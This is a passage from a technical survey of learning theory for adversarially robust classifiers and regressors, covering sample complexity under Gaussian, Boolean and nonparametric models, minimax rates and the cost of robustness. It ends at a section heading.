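The upper bound for averaging and the lower bound for all learners differ by a factor of order log p. Finding out which is loose requires the best possible robust classifier for known means, which Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) derived in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. Suppose the adversary shifts one class by −z and the other by +z. The classes then become Gaussians with means θ − z and −(θ − z), and no classifier can have an error below Q(‖θ − z‖/σ), where Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds t. The adversary's best shift brings θ as close to zero as possible. A coordinatewise attack does this by reducing the size of every coordinate by r, or to zero if it is smaller than r. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that, for this z, the linear classifier with weights θ − z attains exactly this error. It gives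 zero weight to every feature whose mean is at most r in size, because the adversary can cancel those features completely.

The same formula gives the best learner under the Gaussian prior. One replaces θ by m and adds the remaining uncertainty about θ to the noise, which hardly changes it. Bhagoji and colleagues also use this prior to derive an expression for the sample complexity. Here is what the formulas give for p = 1,000,000, σ = 20 and r = 1/2:

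| Examples | What they achieve |
|---|---|
| 1 | averaging reaches an ordinary error of 0.6 per cent |
| 10 | the best learner still has a robust error of about 46 per cent |
| 37 | the best learner reaches a robust error of 1 per cent |
| 99 | averaging reaches a robust error of 1 per cent |

With ten examples, averaging has an ordinary error below one in a trillion, but no learner can do much better than random guessing against the adversary.

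The best learner does better than averaging because it drops the coordinates in which m is smaller than r. When n is about r²σ²/ln p, the radius r equals √(ln p) standard deviations of a coordinate of m. Up to logarithmic factors, √p of the p coordinates are still larger than r. Together they carry enough signal, because the noise variance σ² is also of order √p. For fixed r, the best learner thus needs order r²√p/log p examples under this prior. The lower bound has the right order, and the additional logarithm comes from averaging without discarding weak features.

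The upper and lower bounds differ much more in their published constants than in their orders. At σ = p^(1/4)/32, the upper bound is 524,288 ln p times the lower bound, or about 4 million times for an image with 3,072 values. With r = 1/4, 222 examples are enough for such an image, while the lower bound is far below one example and does not reach one until p is about 16 trillion. The direct calculation above is more informative than the theorems at any realistic dimension.

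### Unlabelled data

Unlabelled inputs can supply most of the extra data that robust learning needs, so a learner with enough of them can reach high robust accuracy with no more labels than ordinary learning requires. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) reports that three groups, including Carmon and co-authors, showed this in 2019.

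In the Gaussian model, one labelled example gives a classifier with an ordinary error of 0.6 per cent. The learner uses this classifier to label a batch of unlabelled inputs, then averages yx over the batch as before, with the guessed labels in place of y. The wrong guesses shorten the average by about 1.2 per cent. They also tilt it towards the first classifier, because inputs whose noise points that way are more likely to be labelled +1. In the example this tilt has a length of about 0.7, compared with 1,000 for θ. One labelled and about 100 unlabelled examples therefore work as well as 99 labelled ones.

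The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues still applies to the total amount of data, labeled and unlabeled, because a learner given all the labels could ignore the extra ones. The method also needs a first classifier that is accurate on unperturbed inputs. If ordinary learning is hard, the guessed labels are poor and the average of the batch can point in the wrong direction.

### Nearly binary features

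A different model shows that the increase depends on the distribution of the data as well as on the attack. In Schmidt and colleagues' Bernoulli model, θ has p coordinates, each −1 or +1. Each coordinate of x equals the corresponding coordinate of yθ with probability 1/2 + τ and its opposite otherwise. They had in mind images of handwritten digits, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white.

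With τ of order p^(−1/4), one example is again enough for ordinary accuracy. Suppose p = 10,000 and τ = 0.076, so that each coordinate agrees with its class 57.6 per cent of the time. The weights w = yx from one example agree with a new example on slightly more than half the coordinates. The new example's margin has mean 4τ²p, or 231, and standard deviation close to √p = 100, so the ordinary error is about 1 per cent.

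A linear classifier needs more data to be robust here as well. If all weights are −1 or +1, the attack reduces the margin by rp. At r = 0.076 this is 760, more than three times the mean margin of 231. A learner can improve the weights by taking a majority vote over the training examples in each coordinate, but it needs about 40 examples to reach a robust error of 1 per cent at this radius. Schmidt and colleagues prove that every linear learner needs at least order r²p/log p examples, which is √p/log p if r has the same order as τ. At a radius above 3τ, more data does not help, because every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6.

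A learner that first rounds every coordinate to the nearer of −1 and +1 does not need extra examples for robustness. An adversary with r below 1 cannot change the sign of any coordinate, so rounding restores the original input exactly, and one example is enough. The ratio between robust and ordinary sample complexity in this model is therefore 1, but it is of order √p, up to a logarithm, if only linear learners are allowed. The lower bound for the Gaussian model holds for all learners, so no similar preprocessing can get around it.

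### An adversarial signal-to-noise ratio

Schmidt and colleagues asked when the robust error first becomes small. Dan and colleagues asked how fast it then approaches the lowest possible value. They allow noise with any covariance matrix Σ and an adversary who can choose perturbations from any convex symmetric set. Their central quantity is the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio

s = 2‖θ − z‖/σ

For general Σ, one measures the length relative to the noise in each direction. Again, z is the allowed shift that brings θ closest to zero, so the lowest possible robust error is Q(s/2), which is 2.3 per cent at s = 4.

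The ordinary signal-to-noise ratio, 2‖θ‖/σ, can be a useless guide to robustness. Dan and colleagues give an example with σ = 1, r = 6/√p and two possible means of length 6. If all coordinates of the mean equal 6/√p, the adversary can cancel them all, so no classifier has a robust error below 1/2. If the first coordinate is 6 and the others are zero, the adversary has little effect when p is large, and the lowest robust error is close to one in a billion.

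Their learner estimates the mean and covariance from the data and computes the best robust classifier for these estimates. Its excess risk relative to the best robust classifier is at most of order

s·exp(−s²/8)·p/n.

They also prove that no learner can improve on exp(−(1/8 + o(1))s²)·p/n in the worst case over all models with the same s, where o(1) vanishes as s grows. The proof again uses ordinary learning as a special case. It takes any ordinary Gaussian problem with mean μ and independent noise, and moves each coordinate of μ away from zero by r, a shift the adversary can undo. Robust learning for the new mean is then at least as hard as ordinary learning for μ, and s equals the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio of the original problem. The adversary therefore does harm by reducing s, but once s is fixed, robustness does not change the order of the worst-case excess risk, apart from the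 factors in s.

This harm can be large. For a Euclidean adversary and σ = 1, the best shift shortens θ by r, which multiplies exp(−s²/8) by exp(r‖θ‖ − r²/2). With ‖θ‖ = 6, this multiplier is about 245 for r = 1 and about 22,000 for r = 2. It is large partly because the ordinary excess risk is so small. Even at r = 1, the lowest robust error is only about 3 in 10 million.

Averaging does not attain this rate, because it converges to θ instead of θ − z. Dan and colleagues simulated this with 50 features and r = 0.1. In one of their cases, the first coordinate of θ is 1.1 and the others are 0.1, so the adversary can cancel all but the first. As the data grows, the robust error of averaging approaches 19.9 per cent, compared with 15.9 per cent for the best classifier. This gap did not matter in the regime Schmidt and colleagues studied, because the limit of averaging already had a tiny robust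 error.

### 1/8 or 1/2

The abstract on the conference's web page for Dan and colleagues' paper has exp(−s²/2) in place of exp(−s²/8). At s = 4, the first is smaller by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. A reader who combined that abstract with the definition above would expect an excess risk far below the proven lower bound.

Most likely, the definition of s changed and the theorem did not. If s is defined without the factor 2, as ‖θ − z‖/σ, then exp(−s²/2) equals exp(−s²/8) under the current definition. Both full versions of the paper have 1/8 in the abstract and in the theorems. The simulation caption in Dan and colleagues supports this reading, because it gives a ratio of 1 for the case above, whereas the definition in the text gives 2. The factor 2 comes from older work on ordinary classification, where the ratio measures the distance between the two class means instead of each mean's distance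 from the midpoint.

The constant also follows from the error formula. A linear classifier whose margin is δ standard deviations below the maximum has an error of Q(s/2 − δ). For small δ, this exceeds Q(s/2) by about δ times the Gaussian density at s/2, which is exp(−s²/8)/√(2π). Estimating the mean and covariance introduces errors of order √(p/n). Because the best classifier maximises the margin, these errors reduce it only in proportion to their square, so δ is of order s·p/n.

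The upper bound has an extra factor of s, and the lower bound that Dan and colleagues take from ordinary learning has a factor of 1/s. The two therefore differ by a factor of s², or 16 at s = 4, before any constants. Despite the paper's title, the result is not sharp in the sense that the ratio of the bounds tends to one.

The rate also applies to a different range of sample sizes from the one Schmidt and colleagues studied. The learner has to invert its estimate of the covariance matrix, which is impossible with fewer than p examples, so the bound does not apply to the earlier example with a million features and 99 training examples.

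### Without the Gaussian assumption

The excess risk falls as fast as 1/n because the data are assumed to be Gaussian. Suppose p = 1,000, s = 4, and the learner may exceed the lowest robust error by 1 percentage point. Ignoring constants and the factors in s, the Gaussian rate requires exp(−2)·1,000/0.01, or about 13,500 examples. The agnostic bound of Hanneke and Shaeiri, which holds for every distribution, requires about 330,000 when the lowest error is 2.3 per cent.

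*Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Dohmatob, 2024) assumes only mild regularity of the distribution of the features in each class and allows attacks in any norm. Its learner minimises smoothed versions of the robust error, with the amount of smoothing set by the number of examples n and the number of features p. For linear classifiers, it can achieve the minimax excess risk of order √(p/n), up to logarithmic factors, although the optimisation problems may become rougher. This is the usual agnostic rate, and it gives on the order of 10 million examples for an excess risk of 1 percentage point with p = 1,000.

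According to Dohmatob, the excess risk improves to order 1/n, which does not depend on the dimension, if the two classes are well separated. For linear classifiers, the order is thus 1/n, p/n or √(p/n), depending on the assumptions about the data.

### Bit flips on the Boolean cube

Now suppose that inputs are strings of p bits and the adversary can flip up to b bits. Rounding no longer helps, because the perturbed string is also a valid input. Its true label may differ from the original's, so the results below use Gourdeau's definition of robust error, which compares the prediction on the perturbed string with that string's true label. Under this definition, the true rule always has zero robust error.

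With uniformly random strings, the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with b. Suppose the true rule is an AND of 2b features, so the label is 1 only if all of them are 1. A random string satisfies this with probability 4^(−b), so with far fewer than 4^b examples the learner almost certainly sees only the label 0. It then can't distinguish this rule from an AND of 2b other features.

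For at least half of all strings, however, at most b of the first rule's features are 0. The adversary flips these to 1, so the first rule now gives the label 1, while the second almost always still gives 0. Whatever the learner predicts on the altered string is wrong under one of the two rules, so its robust error is about 1/4 or more under at least one of them. For b = 10, 4^b is about a million, and 100,000 examples are not enough. Under the more common definition, which uses the label of the original string, the problem would not be realizable, since the first rule would make robust errors on about half of all strings.

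If b is at most a constant times log p, then 4^b is at most polynomial in p, and a standard learner succeeds with polynomially many examples. It starts with the AND of all features and removes every feature that is 0 in some example with label 1. If the true rule is short, examples with label 1 are common enough for the learner to find the rule exactly. If the rule is long, a random string usually has zeros in more than b of the rule's features, so b flips cannot produce a string with label 1. The learner never removes a feature of the true rule, so it also predicts 0 for every string within b flips.

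The threshold for polynomial learning is therefore a budget of order log p. Gourdeau and co-authors proved this for ANDs and extended the positive result to decision lists, which check conditions in order and output the label of the first one satisfied. If each condition is an AND of at most k features, with k fixed, polynomially many examples are again enough against about log p flips. The lower bound also applies to decision lists because every AND can be written as one.

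Only the threshold is tight here. For b = 10 and a robust error of 1 per cent, the argument for the upper bound requires the learner to identify every rule with up to 34 conditions. Under a rule with 34 conditions, an example with label 1 appears only about once in 17 billion draws, so the argument needs billions of examples, while the lower bound is about a million.

For larger budgets, one obstacle applies to every class. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved in 2018 that if a classifier errs on 1 per cent of uniformly random p-bit strings, an adversary with fewer than 1.17√p flips can raise its error to 50 per cent when p is large. The adversary needs the most flips when the misclassified strings form a Hamming ball, which is the set of all strings within a given number of flips of one string, because no other set of the same size has fewer strings nearby. For example, the strings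 with at least p/2 + 1.16√p ones form such a ball, and half of all strings are within 1.16√p flips of it. With p = 10,000, this is 116 flips, or 1.2 per cent of the bits. To withstand that many flips, a learner must make its ordinary error much smaller than 1 per cent.

### Why robustness can cost more data without changing the worst-case rate

In the Gaussian example with a million features, the learner needed 1 example for ordinary accuracy and 99 for robustness. The VC dimension of half-spaces through the origin is the number of features, p, so at ε = 0.01 the distribution-free rate p/ε is 100 million examples before constants. Because the ordinary problem was unusually easy, robustness could require about 100 times as many examples and still need only about a millionth of that number.

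The 2026 results compare the hardest distribution for ordinary learning with the hardest one for robust learning, whereas Schmidt and colleagues compare the two kinds of learning on the same distributions. Schmidt and colleagues left open whether order p examples are also enough for half-spaces with an adversary at test time. The VC bound of Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal showed the same year that order p is enough, and order r²√p is well within that limit.

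For a single distribution, the gap can be as large as the whole distribution-free rate. One construction uses d of the three-point groups from the local-learner example, each with one input labelled 1, one labelled 0 and a middle point. Here, however, the adversary can reach the middle point from both outer inputs. H can label the middle points in any way, so its VC dimension is d. In each group only one of the two outer inputs ever occurs, and a coin toss decides which.

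Every classifier in H then has zero ordinary error, so ordinary learning needs no data. A robust classifier must give each middle point the label of the outer input that occurs, and the learner can identify that input only by seeing an example from the group. If one group has most of the probability and the others are rare, this is the standard lower-bound construction for ordinary learning, and the learner needs on the order of d/ε examples. The adversary has made an easy problem hard, but the ordinary worst case for H already includes the hard problem, with the middle points as inputs.

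## Tight rates when only smoothness is assumed

The bounds so far assume either a class H of finite VC dimension or a parametric model such as two Gaussian classes. Nonparametric statistics assumes only that the average label changes gradually with the input, and the learner may output any function. Theorists now know the minimax rate under attack in this setting for both regression and classification. Each rate is the sum of the ordinary rate, which shrinks as the sample grows, and a term that depends on the radius r and does not shrink.

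### The rate without an adversary

Let f(x) be the average label at input x. For β ≤ 1, f has smoothness β if |f(x) − f(z)| is at most C‖x − z‖^β for all inputs x and z, with a fixed constant C. At β = 1 this limits the slope of f. For β > 1, f must have bounded derivatives up to order k, the largest whole number below β, and its order-k derivatives must satisfy a similar condition. Each of the p coordinates of x lies between 0 and 1, and their joint density stays between two positive constants, so data can occur anywhere in this range.

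To estimate f at x, a learner can average the labels in a small cube of width h around x. The cube contains about nh^p examples, so the noise in the average is of order 1/√(nh^p). For β ≤ 1, f changes by at most order h^β within the cube. For larger β, the learner gets an error of the same order h^β by fitting a polynomial instead of an average. The two errors balance at h = n^(−1/(2β+p)), where both are of order

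n^(−β/(2β+p)).

No learner can improve on this order, and the rate is slow when p is large. With β = 1 and p = 10, the error falls like n^(−1/12), so halving it takes 4,096 times as many examples. For an image with 3,072 values, even a rate of n^(−1/4) would require β = 1,536.

### Predicting a number under attack

Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, add an adversary to this problem. The label is now a number, equal to f(x) plus noise, and the learner's prediction at a perturbed input z counts against f(x), the value at the original input. For the average absolute error at the worst z in U(x), the minimax rate is

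r^min(β,1) + n^(−β/(2β+p)).

Averaging a higher power of the error raises both terms to that power. The rate is the same for perturbation sets of any shape, as long as their size is of order r and the adversary can move inputs a distance of order r along some fixed line.

The two terms are equal at a critical radius, above which the radius term is larger. The critical radius is n^(−1/(2β+p)) for β ≤ 1 and n^(−β/(2β+p)) for β > 1. With p = 2 and 10,000 examples, it is 0.046 at β = 0.5, 0.1 at β = 1 and 0.025 at β = 4. For β ≤ 1, it equals the width h of the cube over which the learner averages, so an adversary with a smaller radius can't move an input much further than the distance over which the learner already averages. For β > 1, the attack changes f by order r however smooth f is, while the ordinary error keeps falling as β grows, so the critical radius shrinks.

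An estimator with small ordinary error can still miss this rate, because an adversary can exploit isolated errors, as in the class with the holes. In Peng and Yang's example, an estimator is wrong only at about eⁿ evenly spaced points, and an adversary with radius e⁻ⁿ can reach one. To rule out isolated errors, their own estimator divides the input space into cells of width h and uses a single fitted polynomial throughout each cell. The best h is of order n^(−1/(2β+p)) or r, whichever is larger.

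### Fano's method

The lower bound uses Fano's method, which reduces estimation to identifying which of several functions produced the data. It starts with J functions that all have smoothness β and lie at least 2s apart. If a learner's error is below s, the function nearest to its estimate is the one that produced the data. But if the n examples contain I nats of information about the choice among the J functions, any guess is wrong with probability at least 1 − (I + ln 2)/ln J. So when I + ln 2 is at most half of ln J, every learner has an error of at least s at least half the time on at least one of the J functions.

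For the ordinary rate, one divides the space into h^(−p) cells and adds a bump of height h^β in some of them. One can choose J patterns of bumps, with ln J of order h^(−p), so that any two differ in at least a fixed share of the cells. The functions differ by order h^β, so n examples provide at most order nh^(2β) units of information. If h is a small multiple of n^(−1/(2β+p)), this is too little to identify the pattern, and every learner has an error of at least order h^β.

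Peng and Yang add the bumps to a function that already changes by order r^min(β,1) when an input moves by r. The usual choice, a function that is zero everywhere, would not work here because an attack hardly changes an almost flat prediction. For β ≤ 1, their function looks like a row of ridges with flat tops and flat valleys, repeating every 8r. An attack can change a prediction that follows the ridges by that same order, while smoothing the ridges away causes an error of that order even without an attack. Because of the flat parts, the learner can't avoid both errors by changing the function only in a few small places. This is true even if the learner knows f exactly, so no amount of data removes the radius term.

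### The cost of not knowing β

Choosing h for the estimator requires knowing β and r. Peng and Yang also give a version that requires neither, based on a method by Oleg Lepski. For each input, it compares fits of different widths and uses the widest fit that agrees, up to noise, with all the narrower ones. In this version, n/log n replaces n in the ordinary term. With 10,000 examples, this is like losing about eight ninths of the data.

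Nobody knows whether this loss is avoidable. Without an adversary, it is avoidable for the average error but not for the error at one given input. An attack falls between these two cases, because it replaces the error at a random input by the largest error in a small region around it.

### Boundary susceptibility

In classification, f(x) is the probability that the label at x is 1, usually written η(x). The Bayes classifier predicts 1 where η(x) ≥ 1/2 and has the lowest possible ordinary error, called the Bayes risk. A small attack can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one only near a classifier's decision boundary.

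Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, measure this danger by the boundary susceptibility B of a classifier, the probability that it assigns both labels somewhere within distance r of a random input. Let E₀ be the classifier's ordinary excess risk, and let Eᵣ be its robust error minus the Bayes risk. They prove that, for every classifier and every distribution,

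(E₀ + B)/2 ≤ Eᵣ ≤ E₀ + B.

The proof treats each input x separately. Let Δ = |η(x) − 1/2|, so the Bayes classifier errs at x with probability 1/2 − Δ. Suppose first that the classifier assigns the same label to all points within r of x. The adversary then can't change the prediction, so the robust excess at x equals the ordinary excess, and x contributes nothing to B.

Suppose both labels occur within r of x. The adversary can then cause an error whatever the true label is, so the robust error at x is 1 and the excess is 1/2 + Δ. This x contributes 1 to B and either 0 or 2Δ to E₀, so it adds between 1 and 1 + 2Δ to the sum. The excess is at least half of this contribution because 1/2 + Δ is half of 1 + 2Δ, and it is at most the whole contribution because Δ is at most 1/2, which makes the excess at most 1. Averaging over x gives both inequalities.

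The problem no longer involves an adversary. It only requires estimating the probability that an input lies within r of the decision boundary, which depends on the boundary and the input distribution alone.

### The margin condition and the rate

The length of the boundary depends on how often η is close to 1/2. The margin condition with exponent α requires that

P(|η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α for all t > 0,

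so a larger α means fewer inputs whose labels are nearly coin tosses. If η crosses 1/2 with a steady slope, α is 1. If η flattens out like a signed square, (x − 1/2)|x − 1/2|, where it crosses, α is 1/2.

This condition also speeds up ordinary learning. If the estimate of η is off by at most u, the classifier can differ from the Bayes classifier only where η is within u of 1/2. Such inputs have probability of order u^α, and each wrong choice costs at most 2u. The excess risk is therefore of order u^(1+α). Zhang and colleagues prove that the minimax rate for Eᵣ is

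n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+p)) + ψ(r),

where the radius term ψ(r) has three regimes:

| Condition | Order of ψ(r) |
|---|---|
| αβ < 1 | r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) |
| αβ = 1 and β > 1 | r log(e/r) |
| αβ > 1, or αβ = 1 and β ≤ 1 | r |

The result assumes that αβ is at most p and that α·min(β,1) is at most 1. If the second product exceeded 1, η could not cross 1/2 inside the cube, and a constant classifier would be best at every radius.

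To attain the rate, the learner fits polynomials in cells as before and predicts 1 where the fit is at least 1/2. But when αβ < 1, the cells must be wider than in regression. The decision boundary passes mainly through cells where η is within order h^β of 1/2. These cells have total volume at most of order h^(αβ), and a cell of width h contains boundary of area order h^(p−1), so the total boundary area is at most of order h^(αβ−1). The adversary can change predictions within r of the boundary, and this strip has probability at most of order r·h^(αβ−1). This bound grows as the cells shrink, because smaller cells allow a more winding boundary. Balancing it against the approximation error h^(β(1+α)) gives a width of order r^(1/(β+1)). With β = 1 and r = 0.01, that is 0.1, compared with 0.01 in regression at the same radius.

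Smoothness can also differ between inputs. Zhang and colleagues show that the ordinary term then depends on the harmonic mean of the smoothness values, while the radius term depends only on the smallest value. For two inputs with smoothness 1 and 3, α = 0.5 and 10,000 examples, the ordinary term is 0.016, compared with 0.032 if both inputs have smoothness 1. The radius term is the same in both cases.

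### Erasing a region or keeping its boundary

For the lower bound, suppose η is slightly above 1/2 except in a thin slab of width h, where it dips below 1/2 by order h^β. A classifier can assign the same label inside the slab as on both sides, but it is then wrong throughout the slab, which adds order h·h^β = h^(β+1) to its ordinary risk. Or it can label the slab correctly, in which case the adversary can exploit a strip of width of order r along the slab's boundary, which adds risk of order r. Either way the added risk is at least of order min(h^(β+1), r). The adversary gains most from slabs of width about r^(1/(β+1)), for which both options add risk of order r.

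The margin condition limits the number of such slabs. They all lie where η is within order h^β of 1/2, so their total volume is at most of order h^(αβ) and their number is at most of order h^(αβ−1). Multiplying this number by r gives the radius term for αβ < 1. When αβ > 1, a single boundary already gives a term of order r. In the case with the logarithm, the distribution has slabs of widths 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on, and each one that is wide enough contributes order r.

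When β = 1, p = 2, α = 0.5 and r = 0.01, the rate is n^(−0.375) + r^0.75, and the radius term, r^0.75, is about 0.032. Since h is 0.1, the construction has about three slabs that contribute about 0.01 each, ignoring constants. The ordinary term, n^(−0.375), is 0.18 with 100 examples and reaches 0.032 at 10,000. With a million examples it falls to 0.006, but the sum is still 0.037. Beyond about 10,000 examples, more data does not improve the order of the guarantee.

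This threshold is only a rough guide, because the theorem does not specify the constants. If the constant in the ordinary term were ten times the one in the radius term, the threshold would rise from 10,000 to about 4.6 million. In the regression problem with the same β, p and r, the corresponding threshold is 100 million.

An adversary that does not respond to the learner's classifier does much less harm, because it can't target the learned decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues report that Xing and co-authors (2021) found a radius term of r^(β(1+α)) for β ≤ 1 when the perturbations are random or depend only on the true η. In the example, this term is 0.001 instead of 0.032.

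### What the benchmark does

The radius term survives because Eᵣ compares a robust error with the ordinary Bayes risk, which no robust classifier may be able to attain. One can split the comparison into two parts:

Eᵣ = (robust error − lowest possible robust error) + (lowest possible robust error − Bayes risk).

More data can reduce only the first part. The second is the error that the attack causes even when the learner already knows the distribution, and Zhang and colleagues prove that its worst-case order is exactly ψ(r). The p/n rate for Gaussian data and the agnostic bound of Hanneke and Shaeiri have no such irreducible term because they measure error relative to robust benchmarks.

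A one-dimensional example shows how much the choice matters. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the label be 1 if and only if x exceeds 1/2. (This η is not smooth, because it jumps at 1/2, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) The Bayes risk is 0. With r = 0.01, the adversary can cause an error on any point within 0.01 of a classifier's threshold, so the lowest robust error is 0.02. Any threshold within 0.01 of 1/2 attains it. A learner that places its threshold halfway between the nearest examples on either side of 1/2 lands within that distance with 99 per cent confidence after about 230 examples. Its excess risk is then zero relative to the best robust classifier, but never falls below 0.02 relative to the Bayes risk.

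For general smooth η, the results of Zhang and colleagues do not determine the rate under the robust benchmark. Their upper bound still applies, because the robust excess is at most Eᵣ. But their lower bound ψ(r) comes entirely from the second part of the split and gives no lower bound on the first.

The classifiers that attain the two benchmarks can nevertheless be almost the same. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds the distance between the decision regions of the best robust classifier and the Bayes classifier, assuming that the difference between the two class densities grows at least linearly with distance from the Bayes boundary. The bound is of order r if that boundary is smooth and √r if it has corners. The best earlier bound was r^(1/(p+2)), which is 0.68 for r = 0.01 and p = 10.

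The square root comes from corners in the boundary. In two dimensions, cutting off a corner of size h misclassifies an area of order h². Each mistake there adds a loss of order h, so the total loss is of order h³. The cut also shortens the boundary by order h, which removes a strip of probability of order rh that the adversary could exploit. Cutting is therefore worthwhile as long as h³ is below rh, which holds for h up to about √r.

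For a classifier trained on a finite sample, Morris and colleagues obtain the same distances with high probability. If the boundary is smooth, their proof requires roughly r^(−2p) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors and a slight increase in the size of the exponent. For p = 3 and r = 0.01, r^(−2p) is a trillion. Their heuristic estimate is about r^(−p), or a million, and they attribute the difference to a technical step in the proof.

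### The trade-off curve

A learner may also have to keep its ordinary error low. Zhang and colleagues calculate the best possible robust guarantee when the ordinary excess risk may be at most ε, for β ≤ 1 and αβ < 1. The ordinary term in n stays the same, but the radius term becomes

- r^(αβ) if ε is at most r^(β(1+α)),
- r·ε^(−(1−αβ)/(β(1+α))) for ε between that value and r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)),
- ψ(r), as before, if ε is larger.

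In the example with r = 0.01, the radius term is 0.032 when ε is at least 0.032. It rises to 0.05 at ε = 0.008 and to 0.1 at ε = 0.001, and stays there for smaller ε. A learner with a strict limit on ordinary error can't erase thin slabs, so their boundaries remain open to attack. Reaching ε = 0.001 takes roughly 100 million examples, ignoring constants.

Therefore, when r is well above the radius at which the two terms balance, no classifier can attain both the best ordinary rate and the best robust rate over the whole family of distributions. The loss can be modest. For example, with one input, β = 1, α = 0.5 and r = 1/√n, requiring the best ordinary rate raises the robust excess risk by a factor of order n^(1/24), or about 1.8 for a million examples.

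The minimax result is compatible with Morris and colleagues' finding that robust and Bayes classifiers nearly coincide. They fix one distribution and let r shrink, so every slab is eventually much wider than √r and worth keeping. In the minimax result, the worst distribution changes with r and always has slabs of the critical width.

Zhang and colleagues also give a learner that needs to know r but not α or β. It fits classifiers with different cell widths on most of the data and keeps the one with the lowest robust error on the rest. If αβ < p, this attains the minimax rate without an extra logarithm, because there are few candidates and the error from choosing among them shrinks faster than the ordinary term. In a test on 569 breast cancer cases with three features, a version that votes over several splits had an average error of 6.4 per cent over a range of radii, compared with 6.8 per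 cent for an adversarially trained network. The standard errors were about 0.2 points, and the test is little evidence about problems with thousands of inputs. Peng and Yang leave open whether adversarial training can attain the minimax rate in regression.

### Without smoothness: matching the two classes

Even if η need not be smooth, the lowest robust error has an exact description. If the adversary moves an input with label 0 and an input with label 1 to the same point, any classifier must be wrong about one of them. The adversary's best strategy is to pair up as much probability from the two classes as possible, using only pairs at most 2r apart, and the total probability of these pairs is the lowest robust error. For example, if three training examples with label 0 all lie within 2r of the same example with label 1, and everything else is far away, only one pair is possible. The best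 classifier misclassifies the single example with label 1 and gets the other three right.

This is a partial optimal transport problem, which asks how to move one distribution of mass onto another at minimum total cost when some mass may remain unmatched. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, use this connection to study what happens when a sample replaces the true distribution. In their analysis, the learner may choose any classifier, including one that outputs probabilities.

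Kim and Kwon first have to relax the strict limit r on how far the adversary can move an input, because under that limit a tiny change in the data can change the lowest robust error abruptly. In their example, three equally likely classes are each concentrated at one point, and the adversary can just barely move all three points to the same place. The best classifier is then wrong two thirds of the time. If one point moves away from the others by any positive distance, the adversary can no longer bring it together with them, and the error drops to one third. Kim and Kwon therefore let the adversary move an input any distance but subtract a penalty from its gain, such as (distance/r)^m with m > 1. As m grows, this approaches the strict limit.

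Their main results are central limit theorems showing that, in any dimension, the lowest robust risk on a sample, with the cost subtracted, fluctuates around its own expected value like a normal variable with standard deviation of order 1/√n. The theorems require the associated transport problem to have a unique solution. They prove uniqueness for two classes under mild conditions on the densities, except in a degenerate case where all the mass is matched.

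The expected value on a sample can still be far below the true risk. If the labels are coin tosses, the true risk is 1/2, but a classifier that memorises the sample has a robust risk of 0 on it when all the training inputs are more than 2r apart, because the adversary gains nothing by moving them toward each other. The small fluctuation gives no information about this bias. Kim and Kwon remove the bias asymptotically, but only for a smoothed problem in which random noise is added to the inputs. The sample value in that problem is centred at the true smoothed risk.

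They also bound how much worse the best classifier for the sample is than the best robust classifier for the true distribution. If the inputs have a finite third moment, the expected excess risk is at most of order

- n^(−1/2) for p = 1,
- n^(−1/2)·√(log n) for p = 2,
- n^(−1/p) for p ≥ 3.

The proof bounds the excess by a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution. This is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In high dimension, it is about the distance from a typical input to its nearest training example. If the data are bounded and lie close to a lower-dimensional set, the dimension of that set essentially replaces p.

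A rate is possible without any smoothness assumption because the attack itself makes the worst-case loss smooth. When an adversary can move inputs with little penalty, fine detail in η becomes useless, so nearby inputs have similar worst-case losses. If the penalty is (distance/r)^m, the adversary never gains by moving an input further than r, and the worst-case loss can change with a slope of up to m/r. The bound includes this slope as a factor, which grows without limit as r shrinks or as m grows towards the strict adversary. With m = 2, r = 0.1, p = 3 and a third-moment norm of 1, the published constants give a bound of 1,200·n^(−1/3), so guaranteeing an excess risk of 1 per cent would take nearly 2 quadrillion examples.

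As α approaches 0, Zhang and colleagues' ordinary term for β = 1 approaches n^(−1/(p+2)), which is slower than n^(−1/p). The two rates are compatible because Kim and Kwon hold r fixed and compare the learner with the best robust classifier, which can't use fine detail either. Their theorem gives only an upper bound. The Wasserstein distance can be of order n^(−1/p), but that does not show that every learner's excess risk must be as large, so whether n^(−1/p) is tight for this problem remains open.

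## Exact error formulas for adversarial training in high dimension

A matched rate leaves out constants, so it doesn't determine which of two methods has the smaller error at a given sample size, or whether another thousand examples will help. For a few simple models, theorists can calculate the error itself. They let the number of examples n and the number of features p grow together while the ratio n/p stays fixed, a regime known as proportional asymptotics. The error of a training method depends on random data, but in this limit it converges to a fixed number. The formulas apply only to Gaussian inputs and linear or nearly linear predictors, and each covers one training procedure.

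### Linear regression under attack

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, study inputs x with p independent standard Gaussian features. The label is w₀·x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The learner chooses weights w and predicts w·x, with squared error as the loss. The adversary can move x by a Euclidean distance of at most r.

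Without an attack, the error e = y − w·x is Gaussian with mean zero and variance s² = σ² + ‖w − w₀‖². The adversary can change the prediction by up to r‖w‖ and chooses the direction that makes the error larger, so the squared error becomes (|e| + r‖w‖)². A Gaussian error has an average size of √(2/π)·s, or about 0.8s. The average squared error under attack is therefore

s² + r²‖w‖² + 2√(2/π)·r‖w‖·s.

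Suppose ‖w₀‖ = 1, σ = 1 and r = 1/2. With p = 1,000, a typical input has length 32, so the attack is small compared with the input but can still shift the prediction w₀·x by half its standard deviation. The true weights w₀ have an ordinary error of 1 and an adversarial error of 2.05, slightly worse than the 2 from predicting 0 for every input. The best weights against this adversary are 0.52w₀, with an ordinary error of 1.23 and an adversarial error of 1.76.

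### Replacing the data matrix

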